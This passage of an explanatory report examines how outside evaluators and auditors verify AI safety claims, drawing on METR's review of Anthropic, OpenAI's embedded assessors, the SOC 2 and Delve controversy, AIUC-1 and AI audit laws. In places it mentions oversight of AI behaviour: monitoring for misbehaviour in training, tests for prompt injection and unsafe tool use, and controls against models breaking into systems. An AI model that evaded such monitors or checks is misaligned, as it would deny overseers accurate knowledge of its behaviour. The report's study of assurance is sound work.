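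METR also published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers which parts of an argument depend on evidence they can't see. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the withheld information. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A reader can't tell from an evaluator's name how much of its evidence is public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. A reader can check far less of this report than of one METR wrote less than a year earlier.

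### What a reader of the public report would have missed

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate of the speedup was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2.

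METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator without access to the private version of the risk report would have had much less basis for that judgment. METR's freedom to publish this disagreement suggests that Anthropic was not using redactions simply to remove criticism.

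A reader should also ask whether the evaluator changed its report after the developer saw it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, it published two versions of its review and an appendix on the differences. In the first version, METR assessed the report as it was first received, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In the second, METR took into account corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. If METR had published only the second version, readers might not have learned how weak the initial evidence was.

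### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Their terms differ from each other and from METR's terms at Anthropic. The table compares three of the arrangements. Details of Apollo Research's access and publication terms come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

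| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought and past test transcripts |
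| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other terms | METR may say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results about internal-only models |

Under the terms in the last row, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report will cover only released models. If the internal model behaves worse, the public won't learn that from Transluce. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over the company should know. Transluce may also tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

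The rule on interviews has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember or speak about work they don't know well. But it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that contradicts the company. Apollo Research can reduce this problem by reporting what OpenAI refused to confirm and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

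OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing without a good reason. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will publish some of what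 it learns, but its involvement isn't an independent assessment of OpenAI's safety.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. But he argues that it falls short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so the terms could improve.

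### When readers can't see the evidence

Access lets an evaluator look for evidence, but a reader who learns only that METR had employee-like access still hasn't seen any. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes this case in the essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view, rather than also having to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions.

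Cotra gives three reasons for publishing detailed evidence. Other developers could copy safety methods that work, which they can't do from a vague summary. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Published evidence would also make it easier to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low", readers can't judge the quality of the investigation.

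Cotra also disagrees with some of her colleagues about what evaluators should do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Cotra replies to such proposals that most current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Both approaches have a place, because Vendor V's 2% is specific enough to check but a developer's statement that its models are unlikely to escape human control is not.

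Developers have safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about training or computing power, are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive argued in September, withholding those details serves safety as well as Anthropic's commercial interests.

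A developer would give the same explanation whether it was protecting the public, its profits or its reputation, and readers can't see the material to judge. Some details could probably be published in a less specific form. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model objected to the redaction of an entire incident. The model considered the incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether AI systems act as their developers intend, and thought an abstracted account could have appeared instead. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

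Readers should therefore rely less on a conclusion when its evidence is secret, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to weaken claims whose evidence nobody can inspect. METR's finding that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast deserves more weight than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw internal data and has criticised the company before, but less than it would if the evidence were published with it. A second evaluator with the same access could partly make up for the missing evidence by examining the redacted material and reporting whether it agreed with METR.

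Commercial secrets also lose value over time. Training details that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. If agreements set a date when redactions expire unless the developer can still justify them, METR could eventually publish much of the missing evidence, and readers could check how good its judgement was.

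## What SOC 2 shows about paid assurance

Embedded evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, so it is too early to know how independent they will remain. Software companies have a longer record with SOC 2, a report in which an outside accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. US accountants have offered SOC reports since 2011, and many large companies won't buy software from a seller that doesn't have one.

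A licensed certified public accountant (CPA) signs a SOC 2 report and must follow standards from the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, so it is wrong to call SOC 2 self-certification, as people sometimes do. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says that SOC 2 is an examination rather than a certification, and that it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. Still, the company under examination has a lot of influence over the result. It writes the description of its own system, chooses its controls and the scope of the examination, and picks and pays the auditor.

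### How an examination runs

Suppose a payroll company wants a SOC 2 report. It first decides which services to include and which of five subjects to cover: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA publishes criteria for each subject, and the company chooses controls to meet them. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as background checks on new staff. The company then describes its system in writing, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate.

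The auditor judges whether the controls are suitable and designs tests of them. If the company hired 200 people during the year, the auditor might pick 25 at random and ask for their background check records. If 20 of the 200 were never checked, the auditor has about a 94% chance of picking at least one of them and would then report an exception. Auditors also watch procedures and interview staff, but an auditor in a hurry may rely too much on interviews, which amounts to taking the client's word.

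In a Type I SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For the payroll company, a Type I report would show whether it had a sensible rule about background checks, and a Type II report would also show whether it followed that rule.

| Part of the report | Who writes it | What it contains |
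|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Auditor | The scope of the work and the opinion |
| Management's assertion | Company | A signed promise that the description is accurate |
| System description | Company | The services, the technology and the security measures |
| Controls and tests | Company lists the controls; auditor writes the tests and results | Each control, how the auditor tested it and any exceptions |
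| Other information | Company | Optional comments, such as a reply to an exception |

A clean opinion states that, in all important respects, the description is fair, the controls were suitable and, in a Type II report, the controls worked. An auditor who finds a serious problem can give a qualified opinion ("except for..."), an adverse one, or none if there was too little evidence. Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* notes that even a clean opinion doesn't certify that a company is free from breaches. A clean opinion can also come with a list of exceptions that the auditor considered minor, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

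Under the accounting profession's peer review programme, a reviewer from another firm examines a sample of a firm's work every three years. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest that the firm has with its own clients. According to *Public File Search*, from the Florida Institute of CPAs (FICPA), the programme works through education and correction, and can expel a firm that doesn't cooperate. State boards, which grant the licences, can see the results that firms choose to share with them through an AICPA website.

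### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of its clients, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential reports had been public and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, a group of clients writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files. It alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that auditors signed them without doing the work.

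Delve confirmed the leak. Its chief executive told clients that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He called the other claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid. AIChief's *Delve accused of fake compliance deception* and Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., report that Delve later replied in more detail.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Evidence offered | Delve's reply, or another explanation |
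|---|---|---|
| Delve produced the reports from a template | 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software | Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates |
| The conclusions came before the evidence | Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its system | An auditor could still have changed a draft |
| Auditors didn't do their own tests | All 259 Type II reports described the same tests and gave the same results | The results might have been placeholders |
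| Delve supplied false evidence | Its software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings | Delve says that it offers templates, which are not "pre-filled evidence" |
| A few firms approved nearly everything | Over 99% of clients went through two audit firms in six months | Delve says that clients can choose any auditor, and that the firms in its network are independent |

The most quoted figure, 493, is probably the least damning. It counts reports that shared a sentence in the system description, which the company is supposed to write, often using standard wording that many software firms supply. The 259 sets of test results are harder to explain, because auditors must write those themselves. All 259 record that the client had no security incidents, with the same word missing ("because there no security incidents"), and that no customer left during the period. If each client independently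 had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than one in 500,000.

These files were drafts, so an auditor might have replaced the text later. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report, found that a digital signature was the only difference, and says the same was true of the others. That would be strong evidence, but it comes from anonymous people with a grievance against Delve. They also admit that their own company let buyers believe security claims it knew to be false.

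Other companies acted before anyone had established the facts. Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, parted ways, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Sherry reports that technology companies also distanced themselves from Delve. These business decisions don't prove the allegations.

According to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA is looking into allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It says it will act against members who broke professional standards and help state boards deal with unlicensed firms, but the notice contains no findings. Analytics Drift, a technology news site, reported that no regulator had begun formal action by 4 April 2026. On 21 May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as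 unproven.

### Why buyers did not notice

If the allegations are true, buyers received hundreds of reports and none of them publicly raised an alarm. Chio, whose company sells software for assessing suppliers, argues that buyers asked only whether a supplier had a SOC 2 report. DeepDelver gives a similar account from the seller's side, saying that many large customers ticked a box without ever opening the report or the "trust page" that listed the company's security measures.

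Readers could have spotted some of the problems in a single report. All 259 Type II reports included a control that the company had insurance against cyberattacks. The stated result was that the auditor couldn't test this control because there had been no cyberattacks, but an auditor can check whether a company has an insurance policy even if no attack has occurred.

The repetition was harder to see because auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system, and companies usually share them only in confidence. A buyer would see its own supplier's report but have no reason to know that hundreds of others contained the same sentences. This came to light only after a leak made it possible to compare 494 of the reports.

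Badges and trust pages made it easier for buyers to skip reading the reports. As soon as DeepDelver's company logged in, it could publish a page listing its security measures as complete, before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but the company had only run an automated scan. When some buyers asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, the company couldn't produce satisfactory ones and lost several deals. These buyers found the problem without special expertise, by asking for the documents behind the claims.

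Buyers may have had little reason to check the reports closely. Many companies get a SOC 2 report because a contract requires one, and the employee who collects it is finished once the file arrives. But *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on a flawed report may themselves face legal liability.

### Auditors and the software firms that send them clients

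Delve is one of several dozen companies that sell software for SOC 2. Good software connects to a client's systems and collects evidence automatically, so the auditor doesn't have to sort through screenshots. These companies usually can't sign the report because they aren't accounting firms, so many refer clients to auditors who can.

A referral gives the auditor a second party to please. In one arrangement that the AICPA warns about, a single software company supplies a large share of an auditor's clients. An auditor who reports too many exceptions may then lose that whole stream of work, not just one client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that can make this worse:

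- The software company sells the examination as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- It imposes a deadline that ignores how much evidence the auditor needs.
- It can observe the auditor's work or sit in on discussions with the client.
- It charges the auditor for access to the evidence.
- Neither side may criticise the other, even if the auditor has found a fault in the software.

Some companies also advertise a guaranteed clean result, which an honest auditor can't promise. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes a risk of self-review when an auditor examines evidence produced by its own business partner's software. The accounting firm adds that some software companies have listed auditors who don't appear to have a licence.

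DeepDelver's account shows how low prices can go. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and added a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. When DeepDelver later approached the auditors directly, a director of one firm offered both audits for less than $2,000. At an assumed, modest rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work across both audits.

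A month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) warned about template reports. It quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, who said that if you compare any five, "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman competes with the cheap providers, and the journal belongs to the AICPA, so both had an interest in the warning. They had also evidently known about the problem for some time without stopping it.

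The AICPA has since tightened peer review. In May 2026, it told reviewers that examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, should pick several examinations by different partners, often about five, and compare them with each other and with earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer should normally conclude that the work breaks professional standards. The AICPA also planned to contact reviewers early in the process, starting in June.

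The AICPA is also revising the rules for SOC 2 reports. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the public can comment on new criteria until 15 January 2027. A separate proposal would change the rules for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Neither proposal would change who picks and pays the auditor.

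### When companies certify themselves

Schemes that rely mainly on a company's own word have done badly in several well-documented cases. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites based largely on the sites' own answers to a questionnaire. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with the seal to other popular sites, using 2006 data from a service that tested sites for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems. He found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

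Edelman's explanation was that sites that visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from a seal that is easy to get. The data measured trustworthiness more broadly than the privacy practices TRUSTe certified, and about 95% of the sites with its seal were trustworthy. Sites with a rival privacy seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so seals don't always attract untrustworthy companies. In 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle a US government complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised.

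Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, once let most manufacturers certify their own products. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that it had invented four companies and submitted 20 fake products. The programme approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It rejected two and didn't respond to the other three in time. From 2011, manufacturers had to use a recognised laboratory and an outside certifier.

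The closest parallel to an AI safety score is the security score that Pentagon contractors had to report. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and from late 2020 they had to enter a score between −203 and 110 in a government database. Most assessed themselves. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case that partly concerned the false score.

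The Pentagon began including the new Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in contracts in November 2025. It expected about 35% of some 221,000 companies to eventually need a certificate from an outside assessor. Most of the rest, which hold less sensitive information, would still assess themselves. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, as under SOC 2, but a CMMC assessor needs authorisation from the scheme's accreditation body and can't assess a company it helped prepare for certification.

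### The case that SOC 2 improved practice

Without SOC 2, many buyers would have to rely on the seller's word. A small software company might have hundreds of customers, few of whom could afford to send someone to inspect it, but one examination can serve them all. The examination also forces the company to write down its security rules and keep evidence that it follows them. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the journal that companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve.

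Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible auditors and that most auditors use software properly. She represents the profession, so her view isn't independent, but DeepDelver's account supports it in one respect. Some of the group had been through such examinations before and became suspicious of Delve because it asked for so little work, so ordinary examinations had evidently required more.

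It is harder to tell whether SOC 2 prevents breaches. The accountants' case for it is based mostly on experience, not on a comparison of breach rates. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a simpler security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims, but careful organisations may be more likely to join. The figure also may not apply to SOC 2, because companies choose their own controls for SOC 2, while Cyber Essentials prescribes them.

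### Lessons for safety scores

The Delve allegations illustrate how an authentic report can lack rigor. If DeepDelver is right, real auditors signed those reports, so checking the signatures would have revealed nothing wrong. A deployer who receives vendor V's signed 2% result therefore also needs evidence that would have been hard for V to prepare in advance, such as the model's saved answers and log entries from before V wrote its conclusion.

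A deployer should also read the test results, not only the summary. Anyone who read the table of controls and tests could have seen the insurance error. A comparable error in a safety report might be a test of image generation for a model that only writes text, or a success count that doesn't match the reported rate.

Comparing several reports from the same vendor can reveal more than studying one closely. Safety testers have good reasons to reuse prompts and code, so identical methods aren't suspicious in the way identical SOC 2 tests are. But if V's reports on three unrelated models contain the same long answers, word for word, V probably didn't test all three. Confidentiality makes this comparison difficult for a single buyer, but a catalogue operator or a group of buyers could require vendors to submit their full reports to one reviewer.

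Buyers should ask who referred the work to V as well as who paid for it. A catalogue or compliance platform that sends V most of its clients might have more influence over V than any one developer. V could disclose what share of its work comes from its largest source of referrals and whether that source sets V's prices or deadlines.

The Energy Star investigation suggests a direct way to test vendors. A buyers' group could take an open model, remove its safeguards and submit it to several vendors under an invented name. A good score would cast doubt on the vendor's testing. The group could also send a catalogue a fabricated report to see whether anyone reads submissions. Such tests cost little compared with re-running a catalogue's scores, and vendors who knew that any client might be fake would have a reason to test every client's model carefully. The random back-checks in the Gujarat pollution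 trial gave auditors a similar reason to be careful.

Finally, reporting a false score should have consequences. MORSECORP knew its true score for eleven months before it corrected its entry, and it did so only after the government began to investigate. Buyers can use contracts to require that false scores be corrected by a deadline, with a penalty for missing it, so that they don't have to rely on the government to force a correction.

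### Where the comparison fails

SOC 2 examines a developer's controls, while a safety score measures a model's behaviour. A developer could follow all its security procedures and still release a model that helps with crimes on request. A clean SOC 2 report is therefore no evidence that the model resists attacks, nor does a good safety score show that the developer protects customers' data.

A safety test's sample is also harder to generalize from than a SOC 2 auditor's. The auditor who checks 25 of 200 new employees can draw them at random from a complete list. Nobody has a complete list of the attacks a model will face, and attackers will look for the ones the tester missed. An honest, competent safety test can therefore leave more uncertainty than an honest SOC 2 examination.

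In another way, safety scores are easier to check. A payroll company's customers can't inspect its personnel files, but a deployer can test a model with its own attacks before buying it. Anyone who tries to repeat the test on a widely available model could expose a fabricated score. Exposure is much less likely for an internal model or a specialised product that few outsiders can use.

SOC 2 also has safeguards that AI testing mostly lacks. Its auditors need a licence, follow common standards and undergo peer review, and a state board can end their careers. If the allegations against Delve are true, these safeguards failed to stop hundreds of worthless reports, which is a reason to expect worse from AI testing, where anyone can call themselves a red team. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, by the accounting commentator Oliver, argues that oversight hasn't kept pace with demand and that the AICPA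 should police the use of its logo.

An examination of controls could still make a safety score more credible if it covered the tester. An auditor could check whether V keeps complete logs, registers its tests in advance and separates its testers from its sales staff, but someone would still have to judge whether V's attacks were any good. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the maker of AIUC-1, to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

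## Certification and audit rules for AI systems

Several schemes have an outside body examine an AI company or its product, including the joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC. Laws and voluntary agreements are starting to call for such examinations too. A deployer given vendor V's 2% score needs to know whether a scheme tests how the model behaves and who checks the examiners.

### Who checks the examiners

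Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Since anybody can set up as a certifier, a higher body may examine certifiers and accredit them, which means formally recognising them as competent and impartial. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits many kinds of certifier. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review each other, so that a certificate from one country can be accepted in another.

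A chatbot company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, hires a certifier, which sends auditors. Assessors from ANAB, which accredits the certifier, visit the certifier, read some of its files and watch its auditors at work with a client (a witness audit). If the certifier has been careless, ANAB can suspend its accreditation. Accreditation therefore adds a check by a body that can damage the certifier's business and doesn't depend on any one of the certifier's clients. A conflict of interest remains, because the chatbot company still chooses and pays the certifier, and the certifier pays ANAB.

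| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | AIUC, with advice from outside experts | AICPA |
| Examines the company or product | A certifier | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the other evidence | A licensed accounting firm |
| Issues the result | The certifier | AIUC | The accounting firm |
| Checks the examiner | An accreditation body, such as ANAB | AIUC | Peer reviewers and state boards |
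| Tests the model's behaviour | No | Yes | No |

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide which of 38 listed controls apply, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The certifier's auditors read the documents first and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit every year.

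One of the controls requires the company to define and document how it tests that its systems work as intended, but the standard sets no pass mark. A company could keep its certificate even if 30% of attacks on its chatbot succeeded, as long as it had measured that rate, judged the risk acceptable under its own rules and recorded the decision. The accounting firm Sensiba, which certifies companies under the standard, acknowledges that it doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails without them.

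ISO/IEC 42006 is a new standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), it adds requirements for AI to the general standard for management system certifiers. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), mentions skills in AI, auditing, ethics and law, and rules on independence and confidentiality. ANAB accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the audit firm Schellman, in September 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

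ISO/IEC 42006 makes it more likely that an auditor understands AI, but it is not evidence that the auditor can make a model behave unsafely. ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratories, is closer to what a safety score needs because it has an accreditation body examine the specific test methods a laboratory uses. An assessor would still have to decide what counts as a valid red-teaming method, and experts don't yet agree on one.

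### AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 certifies a particular AI agent, and it does produce test results. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that takes most companies four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC reviews the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards, and identifies gaps.
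2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent and records how it performs. The tests cover prompt injection, leaks of data, harmful answers, unsafe use of tools and invented facts.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to an announcement by Schellman (2026). AIUC repeats them every quarter, while the full audit is annual. Sensiba says that the auditor must also review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

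Frequent retesting is an advantage over a single dated score. However, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer therefore has to ask for the latest quarterly results. Because the standard is updated often, two agents certified a year apart may have faced different tests.

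Zeltser also found gaps in the standard's scope. Some safety and society requirements involve judgement, and a company can meet them with documents alone. The standard doesn't define "AI agent" either, so the company decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. It could have an agent certified that only looks up help articles, while its customers use another that issues refunds. The badge appears on the company's listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, where a hurried buyer could easily assume it covers both agents.

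### The interests of the underwriting company

AIUC accredits the auditors itself. A new auditor starts with provisional status and gains full accreditation after a witness audit. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become fully accredited. ANAB uses witness audits too, but it doesn't write the standard, test the product or issue the certificate.

AIUC does all three, and it also sells insurance for AI agents that earn its certificate. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage.

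AIUC has more reason to test strictly when weak agents would add more to its expected insurance losses. In an invented example, AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring an agent, and a weak agent adds a 1% chance of a $2 million claim. Passing the weak agent adds an expected cost of $20,000, so AIUC still expects to make money. If the added chance is 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000 and AIUC expects to lose money.

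The founders' argument is therefore most convincing for failures that are likely and expensive. It doesn't apply to harms that lead to no claim, such as bad advice to someone who never sues. It also doesn't apply to companies that take the certificate without the insurance, or to losses that AIUC has passed on to other insurers. A young company may also care more about signing up customers this year than about claims in three years.

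AIUC also has ties to Anthropic. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC raised $15 million in its first funding round and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann took part. Some of AIUC's founders came from Anthropic. AIUC may have to judge agents that run on models from Anthropic and from its rivals, so a buyer comparing those agents should know about the connection.

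### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

The joint offering of October 2026 combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification of its agent, including the quarterly retests. Bramwell reports that the two partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 adds tests of behaviour to the work of licensed auditors, but the pairing would be stronger if the accountants' oversight also covered those tests. Unless the partners have changed how AIUC-1 works, AIUC still runs the attacks and reports the results, and it holds no licence that could be revoked for poor work. A buyer who sees the AICPA's name on the package might assume that an accountant vouches for the attack success rate.

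In *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, KPMG says the AICPA's revised SOC 2 criteria, which are still out for public comment, should cover AI. The accounting firm lists risks that auditors may need to consider, including poor data, unreliable models, bias and decisions that nobody can explain.

These topics concern how a company manages its risks. Some may enter the criteria only as "points of focus", which are examples to help the auditor, and a company does not have to meet each one. Under such criteria, an auditor could report that a company regularly tests its model and acts on the results, but a buyer would need other evidence that the tests were hard.

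### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require an outside audit. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set qualifications for those evaluators or a test of their independence.

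Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic got a similar description only because METR had negotiated the right to give one.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a legal reason not to invent scores. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the ban probably doesn't cover a false claim that ordinary jailbreaks succeed only 2% of the time. It might also allow a developer to report a real score from a weak test,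 as long as the developer described the test accurately.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law requires an outside audit.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No deployer can read such an audit yet. The audits' value will depend on how strictly the state interprets "independent", how much of each report becomes public and what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a developer with an undemanding framework could get an excellent report.

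### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed rules for outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

Developers who sign agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep the questions out of training data.

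A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, developers may be able to use this second exception honestly and often.

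The full report on a model goes to the EU's AI Office, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A deployer may therefore learn that outsiders tested a model without learning its score.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

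1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

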